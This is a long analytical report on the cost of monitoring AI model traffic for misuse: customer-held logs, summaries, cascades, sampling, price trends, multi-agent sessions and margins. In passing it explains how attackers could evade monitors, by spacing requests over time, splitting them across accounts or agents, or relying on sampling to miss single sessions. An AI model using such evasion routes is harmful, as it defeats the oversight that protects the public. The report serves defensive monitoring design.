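The customer supplies storage in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons. When it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" that lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the suspicious transcripts, but contains no prompts or answers. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's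 security team then reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

The stored records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that the customer's staff can't read these records directly, so reviewers may need another copy of the conversation. On Anthropic's own platform, the system covers requests through the Messages API, its main programming interface, but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents.

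The data must still be kept for 30 days, but the customer now stores it. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic also gets an alert when the software finds something, but can't see the text. Alerts sent only to the customer would be little use if the customer were the attacker. Anthropic still depends on the customer to investigate. This is reasonable when a thief has stolen a bank's access key, since the bank wants to catch the thief, but less so when the customer is a front company set up to misuse the model.

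Until the system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. On Bedrock, they have it until December 31, 2026. Anthropic has therefore served some of its largest customers for several months without the stored history it had called essential. It may consider those customers less likely to misuse the models, but stolen credentials are one of the threats it cites, and large companies have many that could be stolen.

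The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software analyzes | Prompts and answers on the most capable models | Related interactions of business customers | Prompts, answers and possibly reasoning |
| Period | 30 days | No figure in the announcement | Rolling window over data kept for 30 days |
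| Where the data sits | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's storage, or encrypted at OpenAI | Customer's cloud account |
| Who reviews flags | Approved Anthropic staff; on Bedrock, now AWS | Customer; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer; Anthropic gets an alert without the text |
| Who pays for analysis | No separate charge announced | No price in the announcement | No charge to the customer |
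| Who pays for storage and transfer | No separate charge announced | Probably the customer, if it stores the data | Customer |

Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, so customers don't pay separately for the analysis. Amazon and Google run the safeguards themselves when customers use Claude through Bedrock or Google's managed service. Anthropic doesn't explain how it splits the computing costs with them.

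### Storing a month of text and reading it

Suppose a provider handles a trillion tokens a day and keeps the text for 30 days. At about four bytes per token, that is 4 terabytes a day and 120 terabytes in total. If a cloud company charges 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, an ordinary price for storage that software can read at any time, storing it all costs $2,760 a month. Images take up more space than text, and backup copies would add to the bill, but even ten times as much storage would cost less than $28,000 a month.

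Reading the text costs far more than storing it. With a small monitor at $0.075 per million tokens, three quarters of the list price of Claude Haiku 5.5, reading one day's new traffic costs $75,000 and reading the full 30-day window costs $2.25 million. A provider that reread the window every day would spend $67.5 million a month, over 24,000 times as much as on storage.

If a monitor rereads its whole window at regular intervals, the number of tokens read per token served is

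length of the window ÷ time between readings.

A monitor that rereads a 30-day window of traffic every day reads each token 30 times, or 720 times if it rereads the window every hour. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, the provider's daily traffic would sell for $4 million without caching. Reading each day's traffic once would add 1.9 percent to that amount, and rereading the 30-day window every day would add 56 percent.

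Even spending the larger sum wouldn't solve the problem, because no model can process 30 trillion tokens at once. The monitor would have to process the history in pieces, and two related requests could easily end up in different pieces. Comparing every pair of accounts isn't practical either, because a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. The provider needs a short description of each account that software can search and compare cheaply.

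### How to avoid rereading everything

One option is to keep a running summary of each account. Suppose the provider has a million active accounts, each with a 2,000-token summary. Once a day, the monitor reads each account's new traffic along with its old summary, then writes a new one. Reading the old summaries takes 2 billion tokens and costs $150. Writing the new ones costs $750, at five times the price per token. Together, these add $900 a day, or 1.2 percent, to the $75,000 cost of reading the new traffic alone.

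The summary may omit a question about a company's software that seems ordinary until the same person asks about remote access a week later. Keeping the full text for 30 days partly solves this, since the monitor can reread it when a later request raises suspicion. Storage is cheap enough that a provider has little financial reason not to keep both.

An account-level score takes up even less space. The provider already has a score for each exchange from its probe or classifier. It can add these up, giving recent ones more weight, or count how often an account tries variations of a refused prompt. A hundred such numbers for each of a million accounts fill less than a gigabyte, and updating them requires no language model. But a total doesn't record what the requests were about, so two harmless-looking questions with low scores add up to a low score even if together they describe an attack.

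Scores and summaries work best as the first stage of a cascade over accounts. If they flag one account in a thousand each day, the monitor has to reread the full 30-day history of 1,000 accounts. At a million tokens per account per day, that is 30 billion tokens, which costs $2,250 with the small monitor. With Opus 5.5, the same job would cost $120,000 at list price, more than the daily cost of reading all new traffic, so the provider would have to flag fewer accounts or shorten their histories first.

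The easiest way to shrink the stored history is to remove repeated text. A provider that stores every request in full stores the same history over and over. For the 200-step agent session, that would mean storing about 20 million tokens instead of 200,000. The provider can instead store each new piece of text once and record which requests included it. If nine tenths of all traffic were repeated text, the 120 terabytes would shrink to 12, and reading a day's new text would cost $7,500 instead of $75,000. The real share varies with the traffic. DeepSeek's caching figures suggest that repeats made up more than half of its input.

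| What the small monitor reads each day | Tokens read | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole 30-day window | 30 trillion | $2,250,000 |
| New traffic | 1 trillion | $75,000 |
| New traffic and a summary of each account | 1.002 trillion | $75,900 |
| The same, after removing repeats that make up 90% of traffic | 102 billion | $8,400 |
| Full histories of one account in a thousand, including repeats | 30 billion | $2,250 |

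The costs in the third and fourth rows include writing the summaries. The cost in the last row would be added to one of the others. A provider could read all new text, update every summary and reread the most suspicious accounts for about $10,700 a day, less than half a percent of the cost of rereading everything.

Anthropic's method isn't public. Metz reports that the company's software does "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data, which could describe how long a scan lasts, how often it happens or how much traffic it covers. If each scan covers the latest 15 minutes of traffic, the software may read each token only once and carry forward a much smaller record. A language model can't be rereading all 30 days of traffic every 15 minutes, because it would read each token 2,880 times, which would cost $216 million a day in the example.

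Cost is probably not the reason for choosing 30 days either. Keeping a full year of text in the example would cost about $33,600 a month, less than half the cost of reading one day's traffic. A longer window would make it harder for attackers to avoid detection by spacing out their requests, but it would also leave sensitive data exposed for longer, and customers had already objected to 30 days. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues only for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time", not for 30 days specifically.

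### What the customer pays

Anthropic expects storage fees to be "immaterial", which is believable for an individual customer. A company that sends Claude a billion tokens a day would fill 120 gigabytes in 30 days, which would cost $2.76 a month to store at the same assumed price. The company would pay $120,000 a month to use the model, at $4 per million tokens and without caching.

Moving the data can cost more than storing it. Cloud companies charge for reads and writes, and often for data that leaves their systems. At an assumed 9 cents per gigabyte, sending a month of this company's text out of the cloud once would cost $10.80, about four times the storage bill. If outside software fetched the entire 30-day window every day, the transfers would cost $324 a month. That is still a small amount, but it is a good reason to run the monitor where the data is stored. On Bedrock and Google's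 managed service, all the data stays within the cloud company's systems.

The customer's larger new expense is staff. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its security team has to handle the flags that Anthropic's reviewers otherwise would. Some customers prefer this because their own people already have permission to read the material. The total cost of monitoring can therefore rise while the provider's computing bill stays the same. Gogia argues that zero data retention moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer rather than eliminating it.

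### The privacy objection

These arrangements keep the text away from the provider's employees, but not from its software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that software must decrypt the data to scan it, wherever the data is stored, and that the provider still decides what the software treats as unsafe. A customer that doesn't trust the provider to define misuse narrowly therefore gains little from holding the encryption keys.

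Stored data can also leak, and courts can demand it. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. A customer that now keeps 30 days of text in its own cloud account has lost some of that protection, even though its contract with the AI provider still promises zero retention. According to the article, neither company has addressed whether a court could demand those logs in a suit against the provider.

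Providers reply that technical controls can limit what the software does with the data. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and confidential computing can support strong monitoring without routine human access. Confidential computing processes data in an isolated part of the hardware, and a related technique, remote attestation, lets an outsider check which program is running there. On November 25, OpenAI began testing Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to isolate customers' data while the model processes it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not yet published a price.

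This answers part of the objection. Attestation could give a customer good evidence that only the approved program had read its data, but the customer would still have to judge whether that program flagged the right things. Tetali acknowledges unsolved problems with appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a problem because each new version of a monitor is a different program that someone has to approve before it can read the data.

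Privacy also makes monitors harder to improve. Anthropic doesn't use data from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to train its models or classifiers, and its staff can't open a false alarm to find out what caused it. The customer can report that a flag was wrong, but Anthropic may learn little from the report without the text. McKenzie and colleagues' probes improved with only a few labeled examples from the right setting, so losing such examples could mean more false alarms for customers to review.

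## Do falling prices and growing agent use make deeper monitoring more affordable?

Falling prices make deeper monitoring more affordable only when the monitor's price falls faster than the served model's. This happened with Anthropic's list prices in 2026. In December, 1% of the input price of its Opus model paid for about eight times as much reading by its small Haiku model as it had a year earlier. Growing agent traffic raises both monitoring and serving costs. Monitoring cost as a percentage of serving cost changes only if the new traffic differs from the old, for example because many agents work in parallel.

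### How much reading a fixed share buys

A provider that spends a share *s* of its serving cost on monitoring has *s* times the cost of serving a token to spend on checking it. Dividing that amount by the cost of having the monitor read one token gives the depth the provider can afford:

tokens read per token served = *s* × (serving cost per token ÷ monitor cost per token)

If a provider spends a fixed share of its serving costs on monitoring, the amount of monitoring it can afford per token depends only on the ratio of the served model's cost to the monitor's. If a better chip halves both costs, the provider can do as much monitoring per token as before for half the money. If only the served model's cost halves, the provider can afford half as much monitoring per token.

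Anthropic's published overhead is about 1 percent, so 1 percent is a reasonable share to try. The last column uses the 200-step agent session described earlier, where each step adds 1,000 tokens.

| Cost of serving a token ÷ cost of monitoring one | Tokens read per token served, for 1% | What the provider can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | Reading a tenth of the traffic once |
| 100 | 1 | Reading each message once |
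| 1,000 | 10 | Rereading the last six messages at every step, or the whole history every 20 steps |

Even a ratio of 1,000 isn't quite enough to make rereading the whole history at every step affordable. That takes the equivalent of 11 tokens per token served with a cache, and about 100 without one. Rereading a 30-day window every day takes 30 tokens per token served.

These depths are averages over all traffic, and a provider doesn't have to spread its reading evenly. If it read an average of one token per token served and escalated 5.5 percent of traffic, as Anthropic's probe does, it could read 18 tokens for each token it escalated. That would be enough to reread whole sessions step by step with a cache, but it wouldn't help against decomposition attacks that the first stage never flags.

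At list prices, the ratio for Anthropic's models falls between the first two rows. Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for shorter prompts, a fortieth of the price of Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which makes the ratio 80. One percent of the input price buys 0.4 tokens of monitoring per token served for Opus 5.5 and 0.8 for the more expensive model, neither of which is enough to read everything once. The true ratios are higher, because the served model also writes answers and rereads old text, so serving a new token costs more than the input price.

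### The price of a given ability

Most research on AI prices measures the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test, and that cost has fallen sharply. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across the six tests it examined, prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 per year. According to Silicon Canals' summary of Stanford's AI Index, the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

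How fast prices fall depends heavily on the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another group's estimates that the expected cost of a correct answer fell by factors of about 24 and 3 per year on two mathematics tests. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines it found came in the last year of its data and may not continue.

These price declines could help monitoring a great deal. If recognizing a request for nerve gas takes no more ability this year than last year, the provider can give the job to a cheaper model each year while its customers move on to the newest one. The ratio in the formula would then grow every year, and so would the depth of monitoring the provider could afford.

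The customers' side of that argument holds up fairly well, because the newest models don't get cheaper at anything like those rates. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, who wrote *The Price of Progress*, point out that much of the recent progress on tests was possible only with more expensive models. Anthropic's price list went down, up and partly down again:

| Released | Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cached input, per million |
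|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | $15 | $75 | – |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $25 | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |

The Decoder attributed the November 2025 cut to growing price pressure. Seven months later, Anthropic added a more capable model at twice the price, $10 and $50. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs the same, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*.

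### Whether monitors have become cheaper faster

The test for monitoring is how the price of a small model has changed relative to a large one. Using Haiku as the monitor and Opus as the served model, and comparing only input prices, the ratio has moved in both directions:

| | Opus input price | Haiku input price | Ratio | Tokens read per token served, for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 (Opus 4, Haiku 3.5) | $15 | $0.80 | 19 | 0.19 |
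| End of 2025 (Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5) | $5 | $1.00 | 5 | 0.05 |
| End of 2026 (Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5) | $4 | $0.10 | 40 | 0.40 |

In 2025, Opus's price fell by two thirds while Haiku's rose slightly, so the affordable depth of monitoring fell by almost three quarters. In 2026, Haiku's price fell by a factor of ten and Opus's by a fifth, so the affordable depth rose eightfold.

The swings in actual computing costs were probably smaller. Haiku 4.5 needed less computing than Haiku 3.5 for Anthropic's classifiers even though its list price was higher, so the drop in 2025 partly reflects pricing. Haiku 5.5's $0.10 price applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so it covers a monitor that reads one message at a time but may not cover one that reads the history of a long session.

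Broader data suggest a much slower trend. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) uses prices for 318 models on the marketplace OpenRouter, along with Epoch AI's records, to estimate that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. At those rates, if a provider uses an economy model to monitor a mid-tier one, the ratio between their prices grows by about 20 percent a year and takes almost four years to double. Anthropic's eightfold jump in one year therefore looks more like one price cut than a rate that other providers should plan around.

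The monitor may also have to become more capable. Newer models can help with more difficult attacks, and a small classifier may not recognize what a large model is helping someone build. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, the smallest monitors missed many prompt injections that larger ones caught. If monitors have to improve as fast as the models they check, a fall in the price of last year's capabilities doesn't help much. It is still unclear how far monitors can lag behind, and the answer probably differs between a plain request for help making a weapon and a well-disguised cyberattack.

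Monitors that reason in writing have also benefited from newer models needing fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites Epoch AI data in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on a set of university-level mathematics problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million in December. Most of a reasoning monitor's cost can come from the tokens it writes, so a similar reduction would make it several times cheaper, provided the price per token didn't rise correspondingly. But the model being monitored also gets cheaper to run if it reasons more briefly, so monitoring falls as a share of serving costs only if the monitor's cost drops by a larger percentage.

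### When only the served model gets cheaper

Anthropic's price cuts in September 2026 show how a discount for customers can make monitoring relatively more expensive. Fable 5.1 costs the same as Fable 5 for new input and output but 75 percent less for cached input, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic put the total saving at about 25 percent on typical work and up to about 45 percent on work done mostly by agents, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

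Cheaper caching for the served model doesn't make a separate monitor cheaper. If monitoring added 1 percent to the cost of Fable 5, the same monitoring would add 1.3 percent to the cost of Fable 5.1 on typical work and 1.8 percent on agent work.

The two savings also give an estimate of how much of the bill was for rereading. Cutting one item by 75 percent saves 25 percent of the total only if that item was a third of the bill, and 45 percent only if it was 60 percent. Individual users report slightly higher shares for coding agents. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) reports that cached reading accounted for 67 percent of the cost of 8,002 turns with Fable 5 at list prices. The developer tool tokenscope measured 66 percent in one long coding session.

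Both prices and token use changed with Opus 5.5. New input and output cost 20 percent less than on Opus 5, and cached input costs 60 percent less, according to the price table compiled in Vonk's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the total saving at 40 percent on typical work. If cached input made up a third of the typical bill here too, lower prices alone would save 33 percent, and using 10 percent fewer tokens would account for the rest. A monitor would then have 10 percent less to read, but serving would be 40 percent cheaper, so a monitoring overhead of 1 percent would rise to 1.5 percent.

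Using fewer tokens reduces the cost of both serving a model and monitoring it, while a lower price for the served model reduces only the serving cost. Using more tokens likewise raises both costs. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices, because it used more tokens. A monitor would have had more to read as well, so its cost relative to serving would have stayed about the same.

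The advertised 40 percent saving is also only an average. In *Claude Opus 5.5 の「40%安い」は、キャッシュの当たり方で24%にも59%にもなった*, the developer suwa_nobu found savings of 24 or 59 percent, depending on how much of the input came from the cache. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 costs more than Opus 5 at the maximum effort setting, where the model reasons longest.

The effect is largest in long sessions. At list prices, ignoring cache-write charges, the 200-step session would cost about $12 on Opus 5 and $5.60 on Opus 5.5. A Haiku 5.5 monitor that reread the whole history at every step, with cached text at a tenth of the normal price, would cost 22 cents in both cases, so its overhead would rise from 1.8 to 3.9 percent of the session's cost. Halving the price of the monitor's cached input would reduce the overhead to 2.1 percent.

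Served models will probably keep getting cheaper. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the best models now perform so similarly that companies increasingly compete on cost and reliability. Sometimes the cost of monitoring and the price of the served model change at the same time. *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model* (Riley, 2026) reports that on October 7, 2026, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a small model, and halved the price of cached input on Sonnet 5.5, its mid-sized model.

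All of this assumes that price cuts reflect cost cuts. If Anthropic accepted a lower profit on cached input, its serving cost and monitoring overhead didn't change, and monitoring would take a larger share of revenue.

### More traffic at the same percentage

Agents use up to fifteen times as many tokens as chatbots, according to research by the analyst firm Signal65 cited in ITPro. Anthropic reports that the text processed per request in Claude Code, its coding agent, grew 2.6-fold between March and September 2026, while the number of model calls per user instruction rose by more than 40 percent. Together, these increases suggest that the model read about 3.6 times as much text per instruction in September as in March. Diario TI's *Anthropic reduce el costo de Claude Opus 5.5 para sesiones largas* notes that Anthropic didn't disclose the number of sessions or describe the users, so the figures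 may not apply to other products.

In the same data, the model worked 3.3 times as long per instruction, with 68 percent fewer interruptions. People who interrupt their agents less often are less likely to notice when one does something wrong, so software has to do more of the checking.

Spending has grown even faster. Anthropic's existing customers spent nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Inc. Russia. The same article reports that customers of Jellyfish, which sells tools for software teams, had increased their spending on coding agents tenfold since the start of the year, to about 2 percent of their development budgets. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing the company's filing, that the value of the staff's use of Claude, at list price, increased more than 250-fold between January and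 September, roughly doubling every month.

This growth alone doesn't change how deeply a provider can afford to monitor. If a provider spends $200 million a year on serving and $20 million on monitoring, and its traffic grows ninefold with the same mix of requests, those costs rise to $1.8 billion and $180 million. Monitoring costs $160 million more, but it still adds 10 percent to the cost of serving.

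Some monitoring costs become a smaller share of the total as traffic grows. A provider trains a probe once per model, whether the model handles a billion tokens or a trillion, and writes each policy once.

Human review doesn't get cheaper in this way. At the same flag rate, nine times the traffic produces nine times as many flags, so the provider must hire nine times as many reviewers, cut the flag rate to a ninth, or leave most flags to software. Growing traffic is therefore more likely to overwhelm the reviewers than the computing budget.

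Anthropic says companies pay an average of about $13 per developer for each day of using Claude Code. A monitoring budget of one percent of that would be 13 cents, enough for Haiku 5.5 to read 1.3 million tokens at list price. In the coding sessions that tokenscope analyzed, the median peak length was about 45,000 tokens and the average was about 251,000. A provider could read a session of average length five times for 13 cents, although a developer may run several sessions a day.

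### Traffic that does change the percentage

The simplest factor affecting monitoring's share of the cost is how much the model reads relative to how much it writes. Opus 5.5 costs five times as much per token for writing as for reading, but a monitor costs the same for either kind of token. At Haiku 5.5's price, monitoring adds 2.5 percent to the cost of a token that Opus reads and 0.5 percent to the cost of one it writes. An agent that mostly opens files and runs programs reads a lot of tokens, because its tools' output comes back as input. The monitor can't skip that text, because it can contain prompt injections.

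When customers choose higher effort settings, by contrast, the model reasons for longer and a given depth of monitoring becomes easier for the provider to afford. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran Opus 5.5 at maximum effort on its collection of tests, and the model wrote 260 million tokens, against a median of 88 million for comparable models. The run cost $8,708, according to the company's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Having Haiku 5.5 read everything the model wrote would cost $26, or 0.3 percent of that.

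Longer sessions also allow deeper monitoring for the same percentage, because the served model's own rereading makes each new token more expensive to serve. The next table extends the 200-step example, with a monitor that costs a fortieth as much per token and cached text at a tenth of the normal price for both models:

| Steps in the session | Cost of serving a new token, in input tokens | Tokens read per token served, for 1% | Needed to reread everything at every step |
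|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 12 | 4.8 | 11 |
| 400 | 22 | 8.8 | 21 |

Longer sessions make moderate depths of monitoring affordable, but they don't make the maximum depth, rereading everything, any more affordable. In a single-step session, a budget of 1 percent doesn't quite pay for reading the text once. At 50 steps, it pays for reading each message once and also for a running summary that the monitor updates every 20 steps, which takes about 1.6. It doesn't pay for rereading everything at any session length, and in the longest session that would need about 2.4 percent.

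The monitor's own cache matters far more than the length of the session. In the session that tokenscope broke down, the user paid $843 for cached input, $256 for writing new text to the cache and $179 for output, a total of $1,278. At Opus 5's prices, those amounts correspond to about 1.7 billion tokens of cached text and 41 million tokens of new text, including what the model wrote. A Haiku 5.5 monitor would cost:

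| What the monitor reads | Cost | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| New text once | $4 | 0.3% |
| Everything at every request, with a cache | $21 | 1.6% |
| Everything at every request, without a cache | $173 | 14% |

This is one person's session, probably an unusually expensive one, and parts of it may have exceeded the length at which Haiku's price goes up. Still, going without a cache raised the monitor's overhead by a similar factor in the invented 200-step session.

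### Many agents on one task

Growing agent use makes deep monitoring less affordable when agents run in parallel. Anthropic introduced a feature with Opus 4.8 that runs hundreds of subagents in a single session, and the company reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand. Each subagent has its own history and returns only its answer to the main session, according to @IT's *なぜ「Claude Code」で想定外のコストになるのか？*, a Japanese article on how Claude Code uses tokens.

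Splitting work among several agents greatly reduces rereading. Suppose ten agents take 20 steps each instead of one agent taking 200. They add the same 200,000 tokens of new text, but each agent rereads only its own short history, so serving costs about a quarter as much. A monitor that reads each message once still reads the same amount, so its overhead rises from 0.2 to 0.85 percent of the serving cost.

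Overhead is much higher for a monitor that needs the full record of the agents' combined work to detect an attack divided among them. If it keeps one log of all ten agents and rereads it at every new message, it does the same work as in the single long session. The served models, however, cost less than in that session because none of them needed the full record. As a result, the monitor's overhead with a cache rises from 2.3 to 9.3 percent.

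A monitor can't reread all the transcripts together when there are many agents. A thousand agents that each produce 200,000 tokens produce 200 million, and Opus 5.5 can take in only a million at once. Comparing the transcripts in pairs would take almost 500,000 comparisons, and the monitor would read about 1,000 tokens for every token the agents produced. Summaries are the only practical way to connect so much text. Writing a 2,000-token summary of each agent's work and then reading all the summaries adds about 6 percent to the cost of reading the transcripts once. But the summaries total 2 million tokens, so the monitor has to combine them in stages, and a detail that links two agents can disappear at any stage.

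When Claude Code launches the subagents, Anthropic has a record of which ones belong together. But if an attacker runs the agents from separate accounts, the provider has to work out which ones are connected before it can read their transcripts together.

### Compressing repetitive traffic

These calculations may make the problem look harder than it is, because much of what agents read is repeated text. In the tokenscope session, the model reread about 41 tokens for every new one. Morph's *Claude Code Token Usage* cites a more extreme case, in which a user's agents read 5.09 billion cached tokens in 30 days, compared with 3.9 million tokens of ordinary input and output. The second figure may leave out new text that went straight into the cache. A monitor can skip repeated text, just as a provider can leave it out of its stored history, so most of the reported growth in tokens doesn't have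 to add to the amount of monitoring.

Software can also shorten the new text that the monitor has to read. Agents often open the same public code libraries and produce long logs in which hundreds of lines report that a test passed. A provider could check an unmodified public file once for all customers, then record only that an agent had opened it. The provider still needs that record because opening a harmless file can be one step of an attack. If an attacker changes even one line, the file no longer matches the checked version, and the monitor reads it again.

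Removing repeated text from logs works well for exact copies but is riskier for text that is merely similar. If an agent tries a thousand slightly different passwords, the repetition is the reason to be suspicious, and software that kept one example and deleted the count would remove that evidence.

### What sampling catches and misses

A provider can also read only a random sample of sessions. Reading 10 percent of them costs a tenth as much as reading them all, so the provider can spend ten times as much on each one within the same budget. Sampling works best against people who misuse a model repeatedly. If a provider samples 1 percent of sessions and its monitor always recognizes misuse, the provider has a 63 percent chance of catching someone who misuses the model in 100 sessions and a 95 percent chance of catching someone who does so in 300.

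An attack that takes a single session has a 1 percent chance of being sampled. That may be acceptable for spam, where the provider mostly wants to find and remove regular offenders, but it is a poor defense against someone who needs one good answer about a biological weapon. The provider also can't block an answer in a session it didn't select, so sampling can't replace a monitor that runs on every session.

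What a provider samples matters as much as how much it samples. Suppose an attacker spreads five innocent-looking requests over a month, and a monitor can recognize the attack only if it reads at least two of them together. If the provider samples 10 percent of individual messages, it has an 8 percent chance of selecting two or more of the requests and a 1 in 100,000 chance of selecting all five. If it instead samples 10 percent of accounts and reads everything in them, it has a 10 percent chance of reading all five, at the same cost. Sampling whole accounts is better here unless the attacker uses a different account for each request.

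Random samples are also hard to interpret when misuse is rare. If reviewers find no misuse in 10,000 randomly chosen sessions, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A provider with 10 million sessions a day could still have up to about 3,000 harmful ones daily.

Random sampling is most useful for finding what the cheap first stage of a cascade misses, which requires something else to read part of the unflagged traffic. A small sample makes this affordable even with an expensive monitor. If the monitor costs as much per token as serving does, and reads ten tokens for each token in the sample, then checking one session in a thousand adds 1 percent to the serving cost, about as much as Anthropic's entire production system adds on Opus 4.

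## Can free, discounted and low-margin services afford the same monitoring?

Almost any service can afford monitoring that adds about 1 percent to its serving costs, even one that keeps only 20 cents of each dollar after paying those costs. An overhead of 23.7 percent would take nearly all of that company's gross profit, though it would have been a minor expense for Anthropic in 2026. Cheap services have more trouble getting the overhead down to 1 percent. A separate guard model costs about the same per token whichever model it guards, so the percentage overhead is highest for the cheapest models. Probes avoid most of that cost, but only for a company that runs the model itself and has enough traffic to justify training a probe for it.

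### How much of the margin monitoring takes

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue and $2.38 billion in cost of revenue, which Tom's Hardware describes as the cost of running Claude for paying customers. The breakdown has no separate line for safeguards. Running a classifier on customers' requests would most naturally count as a serving cost, and developing it as a research cost. But Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides their cost, so the $2.38 billion may already include some monitoring.

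Treating monitoring as a percentage added to that figure gives a rough estimate of its cost. A 23.7 percent overhead would have cost $564 million, or 3.5 percent of revenue, and a 1 percent overhead $24 million, or 0.15 percent of revenue.

For a company with a thinner margin, the more useful comparison is with gross profit, the money left after serving costs:

share of gross profit = overhead × (1 − gross margin) ÷ gross margin

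At a margin of 85 percent, each point of overhead takes less than a fifth of a percent of gross profit. At 20 percent, it takes 4 percent. Anthropic was itself a low-margin company a year earlier:

| | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Invented host | Anthropic, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $100 | $1.16 billion |
| Serving cost | $2.38 billion | $80 | $1.02 billion |
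| Gross margin | 85% | 20% | 12% |
| Share of gross profit taken by a 23.7% overhead | 4% | 95% | About 170% |
| Share of gross profit taken by a 1% overhead | 0.2% | 4% | 7% |

The hypothetical host would pay $18.96 of its remaining $20 for the expensive monitoring, or 80 cents for the cheap kind. Anthropic published the 23.7 percent overhead figure in January 2025. Monitoring all its traffic at that overhead would have cost more than its entire gross profit for the first half of that year, so the company had a strong financial reason to look for cheaper monitoring.

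### A high gross margin is not spare money

Anthropic's 85 percent margin excludes the cost of developing models. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* points out that this cost counts as research, although models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic has to replace its models that often, part of the research bill is really a cost of staying in business. Counting half of that bill as a serving cost, an arbitrary share OnlyCFO chose for illustration, would lower the margin to about 55.5 percent. A 23.7 percent overhead on the original serving cost would then take 6 percent of the margin instead of 4.

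An independent host of someone else's model doesn't have these research costs, so its 20 percent margin is closer to Anthropic's than it looks.

A company can earn a gross margin and still have little left to spend on monitoring. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. If serving took the same share of revenue as in the first half, a 23.7 percent monitoring overhead would have cost about $590 million that quarter, slightly more than the operating loss. A 1 percent overhead would have cost $25 million.

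Monitoring also uses chips that could otherwise serve customers. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing. If monitors took 1 percent of its serving capacity and the company couldn't replace it, Anthropic would lose roughly 1 percent of its revenue. For the first half of 2026, that would have been $163 million, nearly seven times the $24 million cost of the computing itself. A host with a 20 percent margin would lose $1 of revenue for every 80 cents of computing it gave up. When chips are scarce, the company with the highest margin therefore loses the most revenue for each chip it assigns to monitoring.

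Anthropic can usually avoid that loss by renting more chips or taking some from research. Short-term rentals are expensive, and the $5 billion it spent on them was one of the main reasons for the third-quarter loss. But even if the extra chips cost twice as much as its existing ones, a 1 percent overhead would cost only about 0.3 percent of revenue.

### The floor under cheap models

OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lists the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. Using it to read each prompt once adds 0.75 percent to the input price of a model priced at $10 per million input tokens, and 75 percent if the model is priced at $0.10. The last column of the table assumes that a first stage of negligible cost escalates 5.5 percent of traffic, as Anthropic's probe did in its live test.

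| Served model | Input price per million | Guard reads everything once | Guard reads 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | 0.75% | 0.04% |
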